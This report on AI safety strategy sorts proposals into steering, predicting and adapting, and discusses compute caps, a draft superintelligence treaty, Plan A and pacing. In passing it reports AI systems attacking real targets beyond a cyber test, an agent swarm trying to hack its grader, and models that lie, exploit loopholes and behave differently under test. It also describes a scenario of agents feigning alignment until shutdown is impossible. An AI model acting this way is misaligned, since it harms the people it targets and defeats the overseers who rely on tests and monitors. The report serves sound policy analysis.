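# Steering, Predicting or Adapting: Three Stances in AI Safety Strategy

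## The three stances and how to sort a proposal

AI safety strategy is the study of what governments, companies and other institutions should do so that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) does not cause serious harm. Proposals in the field can be sorted into three stances by what they try to change. Steering proposals aim at the AI itself, by influencing which systems companies build, how soon, and who may build them. Predicting proposals aim to improve foresight, so that people can prepare before a dangerous ability arrives. Adapting proposals leave the AI as it is and change what surrounds it, such as software, hospitals, laws and power lines. No established school uses these names. The division is a sorting tool drawn from older work on risk and on business strategy, and many proposals combine more than one stance.

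### Models, computation and tests

An AI model is a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts while working through examples, until the model can write, program or answer questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the main stage, pre-training, as taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Developers then refine the model and often connect it to tools such as a web browser so that it can act as an agent, pursuing a goal over many steps with little supervision.

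A frontier model is one of the most capable models existing at a given time. An analysis for the California Assembly defines the term as the largest and most powerful AI systems. That is too vague for a statute, so lawmakers set thresholds based on the number of computing operations used in training. According to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the Californian act covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for "systemic risks" at 10^25, as the research organization Epoch AI notes. These thresholds are fixed, but Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training computation for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it grows tenfold in about seventeen months.

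Computing power, or "compute", matters to safety strategy because more of it has consistently produced better models, and because it is expensive and hard to hide. Anthropic, a leading developer, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Few organizations can afford that. But the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls over time. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the compute for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and an offer from another company two years later to match its performance for a tenth of that. The cost of compute therefore limits who reaches a level of ability first much more than who reaches it eventually. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download,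 run and alter, give others that ability even sooner, and their developers cannot recall them.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially whether it can do something dangerous. Some evaluations test how the model performs a task by itself. Others measure how much it helps a person. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomized trial in which 157 people attempted hacking challenges, half of them with AI tools. Both kinds of evaluation can mislead. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which results before release do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk afterwards. They add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

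These strategies aim to prevent roughly three kinds of harm: misuse, loss of control and rapid social disruption. Misuse is deliberate, such as using a model to break into computers or to get help with a biological weapon. Loss of control means AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence up to December 2025, that systems of the time lacked the abilities for this. The evidence has since become more worrying. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), refers to incidents in which AI systems, told only to complete a cybersecurity test, attacked real targets outside it. Those incidents fall well short of an irrecoverable loss of control. Rapid social disruption could occur without misuse or loss of control. If AI displaced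 workers faster than institutions could respond, the resulting instability might be harder to repair than the job losses themselves.

### Three questions to ask of a proposal

Steering means acting to change which AI systems are built, when, or by whom. Predicting means forecasting or measuring what AI will be able to do, so that people can start preparing before those capabilities arrive. Adapting means taking the available AI as given and changing the rest of society so that the AI does less harm.

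The boundary between steering and adapting comes from Bernardi and colleagues, who separate "capability-modifying" measures from adaptation. They define adaptation as reducing harm without changing which capabilities developers create or how these spread. They borrow the idea from climate policy, which distinguishes cutting emissions from building for a hotter world. They don't treat predicting as a separate category, since forecasting is the first step of their adaptation cycle. This report does, because the same forecast can support a ban or an adaptation program, and both may fail if the forecast is wrong.

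That gives three questions:

- Does the proposal change what is built?
- Does it depend on knowing what is coming?
- Does it hold the AI fixed and change what surrounds it?

A rule requiring developers to train models to refuse certain requests is steering, because the answer to the opening question is yes. Teaching office staff to spot fraudulent emails is adapting. A public register of large training runs is predicting, because it indicates where new abilities are likely to appear but doesn't by itself stop a run or protect anyone.

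Staged release, in which a developer widens access to a model gradually, is harder to sort. Bernardi and colleagues recommend it because it gives society more time to adapt, but they class it as a capability-modifying measure because it affects who gets the AI and when. The questions here sort proposals by the means they use rather than their purpose, so staged release again belongs nearer to steering. Adapting takes the available AI as given, while staged release changes what is available.

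The answer can be yes to more than one of these questions, and the middle question is relevant to proposals of either other kind. Advocates also forget this question most easily when they assess their own proposals.

### One risk, three responses: attacks on a power grid

State hackers have already cut power in Ukrainian cities without AI. Bernardi and colleagues worry that AI will let small groups carry out such attacks, including terrorists, who have less reason than a government to fear retaliation.

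Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reports some evidence on how near this is. The security company Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to assemble the steps of an attack. Three models produced a working plan in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others, which the researchers placed at the frontier, succeeded in between 17.9% and 31.9% of attempts. The best foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36.2%, and the best American open-weight model in 5.2%. Frenos did not name the models, which makes the spread hard to interpret, and producing a plan is still some way from causing a blackout. However, the software guiding the models was simple, and a better version might have raised the scores.

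A steering response would be a compute cap, a legal or agreed limit on the computation used to train or run AI. For example, governments could forbid any training run above 10^26 operations. The Californian act imposes duties on the developers of models above its threshold but does not forbid training them. The great attraction of a cap is that if the skill to bring down a grid appears only in models beyond it, attackers cannot get that skill from AI, and no grid operator has to do anything.

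But choosing the number means guessing where the dangerous skill begins. A limit on training also doesn't account for the gains from using more computation when a model runs. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on simulated attacks and found that performance rose log-linearly with the computation used to run them, so each doubling added roughly the same improvement, with no sign of a plateau. An attacker with an older model and more computation therefore gets further than the training figure suggests. A cap also doesn't affect models that people have already downloaded, and it would deny stronger models to the grid's defenders as well.

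Predicting starts from tests and trends. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry an attack from first entry to final goal. One range, "Cooling Tower", focuses on operational technology, the equipment that runs physical plant. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete it in April 2026, but AISI noted that the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections, so the failure was weak evidence of how skilled it was with industrial machinery. In May, AISI reported that a newer version had finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts. *CritBench* (2026) moves the testing even closer to the grid by evaluating models in digital substations.

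These ranges were easier than a real target because, as AISI acknowledged, they had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute then built harder ones. The hardest has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. The testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the result measures the models' ability rather than what an ordinary customer could obtain.

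A forecaster tries to turn such results into a date. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts open-weight models 6 to 7 months behind closed ones in cyber capability. If that gap holds and applies to tasks like these, models that anyone can download could reach the Zero Energy standard in the first half of 2027. Estimates of cyber progress have changed quickly, however. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that two new models then beat both trends. A forecast also protects a substation only if somebody acts on it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that after the Zero Energy result Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess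 their resilience, which is a move from predicting to adapting.

Adapting assumes that attackers will have the capable model. Bernardi and colleagues sort adaptive measures by the stage at which they interrupt the harm. Avoidance makes an attack harder or riskier to attempt, for instance through international agreements to prosecute cyberterrorists. Defense makes an attempt less likely to succeed, as when operators share information about intrusions and use AI to find and patch weaknesses. Remedy limits the damage after the power goes out, with backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid. The US Energy Department is already using AI to find vulnerabilities in the grid and to model how critical systems depend on one another, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026).

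A restart drill is useful whether the attacker used a frontier model, an old one or none at all, so its value does not depend on any forecast about AI. But the work is hard to get done. Sabin notes that many operators are short of staff and money, and testing or upgrading an industrial system can itself interrupt the service.

Advocates of adapting generally propose it alongside steering. Bernardi and colleagues call it a complement, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which is about open-weight models, argues that preparation must reinforce efforts to govern AI at its source, not replace them.

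### Prediction and control are separate matters

The three stances can be misread as points on a line, with steering at one end, where control is greatest and action earliest, adapting at the other, and predicting somewhere between. This would imply that people should move toward adapting if they lose faith in forecasts and toward control if they trust them.

*What to do next?* (Wiltbank, Dew and colleagues, 2006) argues that prediction and control are independent in business strategy. It observes that firms facing uncertainty are usually told either to plan better or to adapt faster. The two differ over how far to rely on prediction, which is central because people presume that what can be predicted can be controlled. But a firm can foresee a change in its market that it has no power over. It can also work with the means and partners it already has to shape a market whose future it cannot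 foresee. Sarasvathy, a co-author of the paper, later called this "non-predictive control" in *Effectuation* and presented it as a complement to predictive control.

Prediction and control are independent dimensions, which give four types of strategy. Planning relies heavily on prediction and little on control, adaptive strategy relies little on either, visionary strategy relies on both, and transformative strategy seeks control without much prediction. Wiltbank and colleagues wrote about firms, so the AI proposals in the table and their placement are this report's additions. In the table, "control" means control over which AI gets built.

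| Type | Reliance on prediction | Control over AI | An AI proposal of this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | High | Low | Hardening the grid on a schedule set by forecasts of AI hacking skill |
| Adaptive | Low | Low | Reporting incidents and repairing damage, whatever the attack turns out to be |
| Visionary | High | High | A compute cap at the level where forecasts place the danger |
| Transformative | Low | High | Public funding for AI companies to build defensive tools together with grid operators |

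The table fits AI safety imperfectly, because a firm shapes its market largely by making things and finding willing partners, whereas a government that caps compute must restrain developers who may be unwilling, some of them abroad. But the table does explain a disagreement that is puzzling on the single line. Two people can agree that nobody knows what the next generation of models will do but differ about control, so one concludes that companies should stop building them and the other that society should get better at absorbing surprises.

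It also shows that a stance can occupy more than one row. A cap frozen at today's level, on the grounds that nobody can say where the danger begins, relies far less on prediction than a cap derived from a forecast. This puts it closer to the transformative row, though it involves little of the cooperative building that Wiltbank and colleagues had in mind. Adapting can also occupy more than one row, since hardening the power grid before a forecast attack belongs under planning and repairing it afterwards belongs under adaptive.

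If-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated measure if AI reaches a stated capability, are hard to sort because they can combine stances. Sorting one requires looking at both the trigger, which is the observation meant to set off the measure, and the measure itself. Suppose a developer promised to stop training stronger models as soon as one of its models completed Cooling Tower. The trigger would be a capability evaluation, so the promise would depend on the kind of measurement that predicting supplies. It would not require a forecast of the date, but it would fail if the test missed the ability. The response would be a halt, which is steering. The promise would resemble adapting only in letting development continue until the evidence arrived, and nothing outside the AI company would have changed by then. If the developer had instead promised to fund grid repairs, with the same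 test as the trigger, the commitment would have combined predicting with adapting, without changing the AI.

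## The case for halting or capping AI development

People who want to halt AI development doubt that tests will catch a dangerous ability in time, and they think humanity could lose control over the future after a single miss. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, set out this argument and a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

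### Why stop before the danger appears

The argument starts with alignment, getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. Nobody can reliably predict how a model will act in situations unlike its training by examining the numbers that make it up. Scher and colleagues note that developers have yet to solve far easier problems. Users can still trick frontier models into giving forbidden answers, and models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users.

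On this view, good behavior in tests offers little reassurance. *AI Alignment Metastrategy*, an essay that favors stopping capability work until researchers have a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, describes a scenario in which AI agents go along with people's wishes only because people can still shut them down. These agents would look aligned until they no longer had to cooperate, and by then they might be running the economy.

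Society has usually made dangerous technology safer by learning from accidents. Scher and colleagues accept that humanity could probably survive AI-assisted attacks, mass unemployment and even wars that AI provoked. But if a misaligned superintelligence took control, nobody could correct the mistake. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, since the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. The 10% figure comes from expert opinion, not from a record of past cases, and someone who puts the risk at one in ten thousand would have much less reason to support a halt.

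No one can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it, so no one knows in advance which training run will be dangerous. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but because of this uncertainty they propose a low limit on computation instead. They also think that waiting for clearer evidence would lead to more intrusive controls, because once a dangerous model exists, governments must control how people run models as well as how they train them. *AI pause the case for ASAP* adds that stopping takes time, and development continues in the meantime.

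### From a six-month pause to an open-ended halt

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that the letter called for a "verifiable" pause without saying how to verify it, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. The proposed pause covered only some AI research and no systems already on the market, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

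AI companies did not pause after the 2023 letter, and later proposals asked for more. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The 2026 conference version of the paper by Scher and colleagues presents their agreement as a description of how such a ban would work. The 2023 letter asked for a pause of a minimum length, but these proposals would keep restrictions in place until a condition is met, which could take decades.

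### The draft agreement, clause by clause

Article I prohibits every member from building superintelligence or permitting work that materially advances toward it. Article II defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody could safely test for that ability, the article presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence.

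Article III puts an Executive Council in charge. At first, its only members are the United States and China, which must agree on every decision. A technical body does the daily work. Its director can change the limits immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

Article IV contains the training limits, counted in computing operations:

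| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Developer submits code and data, uses only approved techniques, and needs written permission from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10^23 | Banned |

The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in the Californian act. It is also lower than the roughly 3 × 10^24 operations that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, so the cap would forbid companies from repeating training runs they have already done. Scher and colleagues chose this limit to leave a margin for better algorithms, and they describe their numbers as guesses. Older models have a separate limit because 50 to 100 models, many of them open-weight, had already passed 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Governments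 can still forbid large improvements to those models. The technical body may grant exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Articles V and VI deal with chips, because a training limit means little if people can train in secret. Within 120 days, members must move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, into declared facilities that inspectors can visit, though the owners keep the chips. Sixteen H100s were worth about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find data centers of 100,000 chips easily and those of 10,000 fairly easily. They are unsure about 1,000, and think that finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. The threshold is therefore far below the size that anyone could reliably detect from outside, and the agreement depends on sales records, informants and police work to find smaller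 clusters. New chips are easier to track because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the most advanced machines for printing them, though China is developing its own supply chain.

Under Article VII, inspectors could check what the declared chips are doing by using cameras, measuring power consumption and rerunning a sample of the declared work. They could also restrict the connections between chips, because training a model requires much faster communication between them than running a finished one. If inspectors cannot verify what a facility's chips are doing, the owner must switch them off.

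Articles VIII and IX restrict research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. They leave medical and other specialized research alone. These restrictions are probably the hardest part for a free society to accept. Governments would interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to keep track of, but concede that a handful of people pursuing a different kind of AI on ordinary computers would be much harder to notice. They also acknowledge that a government could abuse these powers, but think the current path is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

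To help catch cheating, Article X offers asylum to whistleblowers and gives inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours. But an inspection needs the council's unanimous approval, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services and on Article XII, which allows sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes, including against countries that never joined. Under Article XIII, the technical body tests the models members may still train, in case the limits need to change. Article XV lets a country leave with a year's notice, but it must first give up or disable its large chip clusters.

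The conditions for lifting the halt are the least developed part of the proposal. Scher and colleagues suggest an alignment field with a years-long record of solving its problems, agreement that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under global monitoring. They give no test for whether any of these conditions has been met. Because the council acts only by consensus, either power could keep the halt in place until it was convinced.

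### What a compute cap permits

Scher and colleagues chose the 16-chip line to fit the training limits. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, and twice as many at the coarser 8-bit precision. They assume 8-bit training that keeps the chips half busy, which brings the useful rate back to 990 trillion. Sixteen chips then perform about 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second:

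- 10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days
- 10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 63 million seconds, or 2 years

Someone with the largest cluster allowed without monitoring could reach the lower limit in a week, but would have to run it continuously for two years to reach the banned level.

Better algorithms erode this protection. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that continued, an unmonitored 16-chip cluster could match a present-day run of 10^24 operations faster and faster:

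| Years of algorithmic progress | Operations needed | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days |

The same trend would weaken the upper limit, since in a little over four years a legal run of 10^24 operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 today. Regulators could lower the limits to compensate, but the 16-chip line would have to fall to a single chip within about two and a half years. Progress also comes in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years' progress at once. Scher and colleagues therefore insist on restricting research as well as computation.

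The table may exaggerate what a small cluster could do. In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement, one participant attributed about 90% of algorithmic progress to improvements that depend on scale. If that is right, somebody with 16 chips would gain much less than a large company. But a training cap also doesn't limit the gains from using more computation to run a model, which were seen in the simulated cyberattacks.

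### Plan A, and the advice to pause first

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a different plan in July 2026 as a scenario titled *AI 2040: Plan A*. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized the plan's aim as delaying superintelligence until 2040. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the delay.

Like the draft agreement, Plan A relies on a deal between the United States and China and joint control of chips. It differs mainly in letting AI development resume before anyone has solved alignment. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, countries declare their computing hardware and suspend new training while they negotiate. Training then restarts under a rule that companies must publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models, though not release the weights. In Astral Codex Ten's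 *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, the two governments then jointly raise a ceiling on capability, pausing again in the mid-2030s when AI is roughly as able as the greatest human experts. They keep these systems in guarded data centers and use them to work on alignment.

The reason to resume development after a halt is that the halt may not last. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START nuclear arms treaties and their successor lasted a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely two years. Hidden chips could also undermine a halt. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds ever stronger AI. If those estimates are right, a halt of several decades would give a secret project enough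 time to do this, but a shorter one probably wouldn't.

The project calls a full halt "Plan S" and treats it as a serious alternative, preferable for people who expect the deal to be stable and think that training stronger models early would do little for safety. The project leans the other way on both points, without much confidence. Scher and colleagues are more skeptical about using AI to solve alignment. They argue that early systems may be too weak to do it, while stronger ones pose the danger that the research is meant to remove.

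Plan A has a weakness that a stricter halt would reduce. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, an essay from Forethought, notes that data centers would multiply while the deal lasted, and that more algorithms would be published that the governments had judged too dangerous to use. If the deal collapsed, a defector could apply those algorithms almost at once, and the race to superintelligence would be much faster than if nobody had tried Plan A. The scenario's answer is "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", in which China builds its new data centers in Canada and America builds its own in Mongolia, so that each would destroy its machines rather than let its rival capture them. That requires both governments to act as planned during a crisis. Scher and colleagues would reduce the buildup of both chips and dangerous algorithms by restricting research and allowing the council to limit chip production.

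In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) sets out the steps the AI Futures Project recommends. The first is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. The United States should then try very hard to negotiate either Plan A or Plan S, for which Lifland points to the agreement by Scher and colleagues. Development should resume only if the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race regardless. Under this fallback, which the project calls Plan B, the United States would develop AI as slowly as it could without losing to China, while trying to slow China down.

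If the United States pauses first, it makes a concession before China has promised anything and leaves little time for talks. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They note that the first START treaty took nine years of intermittent negotiation. Unless fear of AI made governments move far faster than they did over nuclear weapons, the United States would probably face the choice about Plan B within months.

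### Costs, rivals and the risk of a worse position

Stopping AI would mean giving up its benefits. *Why I'm not doing PauseAI* makes this objection and adds that safety researchers need advanced models to study. The essay also predicted that language models would never become capable agents. That prediction has not held up, but the objection does not depend on it. Astral Codex Ten makes the related point that the longer the world delays AI, the longer it faces pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers that AI might help to reduce.

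Supporters of a halt reply that much of AI's benefit would remain. The draft agreement lets people keep using existing models, which researchers could also study, and allows specialized AI for fields such as drug discovery. Plan A predicts enormous economic growth during its slowdown, and Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." But that growth comes from the powerful AI that Plan A goes on to build, so supporters of a full halt can't claim it as a benefit. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement gives up beneficial capabilities and argue that racing would be worse.

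Critics of a halt object that those who stop hand the lead to those who don't. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Scher and colleagues agree that a halt by cautious countries alone would fail. They propose a global halt that would offer members supervised access to chips, deny chips to everyone else and threaten force against violators. Whether governments could enforce this is a separate question. Lifland replies to the objection that the American lead is of little use, because making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the lead would last.

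In *Press Play To Continue*, Anton Leicht, who works on international AI policy, argues that even people who care only about catastrophic risk should oppose a pause. Leicht points to three favorable conditions that a pause would put at risk. Recurring chip shortages restrain sudden jumps in ability. Several private companies compete at the frontier, so no government or monopolist controls it. Democracies hold most of the supply chain, which gives their legislators influence over the technology. After a pause, the industry might regroup somewhere less accountable.

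In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill to stop the construction of data centers. Leicht thinks a bill like this could pass only with support from people worried about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies, who outnumber those worried about extinction. These supporters would have little reason to wait for a treaty, especially before an election. Leicht therefore thinks the pause most likely to become law is a national ban with no international agreement, after which chips, money and researchers would gradually move abroad. Leicht considers this the worst outcome.

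*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* replies that Leicht treats a pause as a new draw from a fixed set of possible futures, which would inevitably replace a lucky situation with an average one. The criticism is fair, since a pause is meant to provide time to improve the odds. A comment on the piece points out that the Sanders bill would not simply let other countries take the lead, because it would ban exports of advanced AI chips to countries without comparable safety laws. Leicht had already discussed those controls, however, and objects that supply chains can move over time and that other countries could pool the chips they already have.

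Leicht's case is much stronger against a national moratorium than against the draft agreement, which Scher and colleagues designed to prevent this kind of migration. Leicht's case also applies to Lifland's advice, because a country that pauses first is pausing alone for a time, which is what Leicht fears. Leicht would start with transparency rules and whistleblower protections, then build up independent auditing, and add targeted restrictions once the audits revealed what was going wrong. Leicht thinks this could be in place within months to years. Scher and colleagues would object that the audits might reveal the problem only after a company had trained the dangerous model.

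## The case for limiting the speed of AI development

Pacing means limiting the speed of AI progress without stopping it. It appeals to people who share many of the fears behind calls for a halt but expect a halt to collapse, or to leave the world worse off when it ends. Leicht makes that case against a pause but thinks pacing is different. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes it as choosing how fast development goes, with faster progress when security and institutions are coping and slower progress when more acceleration would overwhelm them.

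Anthropic's CEO made the best-known version of this case in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention has time to keep up. A limit like this is steering, because it changes which models exist at a given date. But its value depends on what others, including safety researchers, outside evaluators and legislatures, do with the extra time, because if they do nothing, the limit only delays the same dangers a little.

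### What changed in 2026

Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or hacking. Amodei compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, so Amodei now believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

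Two developments prompted the essay. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. Amodei thinks this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets unrelated to their task, and tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. This worry rests on his personal judgment about the trend, and the case for acting immediately depends on that judgment more than the general case for pacing does.

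Others in the industry had reached similar views. Over 1,000 employees of frontier companies had signed an open letter on pacing in July. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that nobody was prepared for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards were in place, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). OpenAI was meanwhile aiming to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

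People who call for "pacing" AI development disagree considerably about what to limit. Leicht complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, and expects policymakers to adopt a flawed version if no one works out a better one first. The main proposals so far fall into three groups. Input limits restrict the resources that go into better models, safety gates hold development at some level until safeguards are ready, and speed limits control how quickly one generation of models can follow another.

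### Input limits: rationing a company's computers

The AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, has proposed the most detailed set of mechanisms. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) offer four options for American regulation, which they describe as tentative and based on less than a week's work. They think the government could impose some form of pacing immediately, with little setup.

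The simplest option Lifland and colleagues describe is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including the ones companies keep for internal use. The government could enforce it by making companies spend all their computing power on running models for outside customers. Lifland and colleagues regard the pause as a stopgap until rules that allow training are in place.

Under the second option, a company would have to devote a minimum share of its compute, perhaps 70%, to outside customers and another, perhaps 25%, to safety work that it publishes. Auditors with extensive access inside the company would check both shares. For the safety work, they would check only that the company had published all the code and results, with limited exceptions. They would not have to decide whether an experiment counts as safety or capability research, which is often hard to tell. A company that used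 the safety share to build a better model would be giving its methods to its rivals.

Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100 chips and currently uses 55% of them to train and improve its models. The figures in the "before" column are invented, but they show how hard the rule could bind:

| Use | Chips before | Chips under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Serving outside customers | 40,000 | 70,000 |
| Published safety work | 5,000 | 25,000 |
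| Everything else, including training | 55,000 | 5,000 |

Scher and colleagues assumed for their treaty that each chip does 990 trillion useful operations a second. At that rate, 55,000 chips complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 21 days. With 5,000 chips, the run takes 234 days, during which the company can do no other unpublished research.

The company could get around this in several ways. The rule fixes a share, so doubling the number of chips doubles what is left for training. The company could also sell access to a friendly research firm, which would use the model to design better training methods and sell those back. This would formally count as service to an outside customer. A company that is behind its rivals loses little by publishing, so it might openly use the safety share for capability work. Better algorithms would also let the remaining 5,000 chips achieve more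 each year.

Lifland and colleagues expect some of this. They want the government to measure frontier capabilities directly, using an index that combines many tests, some of them private so that companies can't train for them. If models still improved too quickly, regulators would raise the minimums. The input limit would then depend on capability measurement after all, but a measurement error would matter less than under a fixed cap, since regulators could correct it at the next adjustment.

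Training runs may also be smaller than regulators assume. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 operations to train, many far less. The Chinese technology publication 机器之心 reported the remark in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A run of 2 × 10^25 operations would take the 5,000 chips only 47 days. The rationing would therefore still allow a new frontier model every couple of months, though it would leave less computing power for the many experiments that go into designing one. McCandlish's figure is a bigger problem for laws that count operations per model, since 10^26 is also California's threshold.

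### Safety gates and the perplexity proposal

In November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in *People must remain in control of the future*. Labs would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman think that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, so in their view solving alignment would not be enough to justify passing a limit.

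A gate needs a measure of how far along a model is. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. For a passage of N tokens, where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token that actually appeared, p₂ to the second, and so on, the log-perplexity is

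L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and the perplexity is e^L. A lower score means better prediction. Developers also call L the pretraining loss, because pre-training is the stage that drives it down.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's log-perplexity figures. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms per token, GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the mathematical model among 2.1. The differences look tiny, yet they accompanied very large changes in what the models could do.

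Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, without knowing what they will be. He proposes that developers promise not to cross a first limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of checking the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect.

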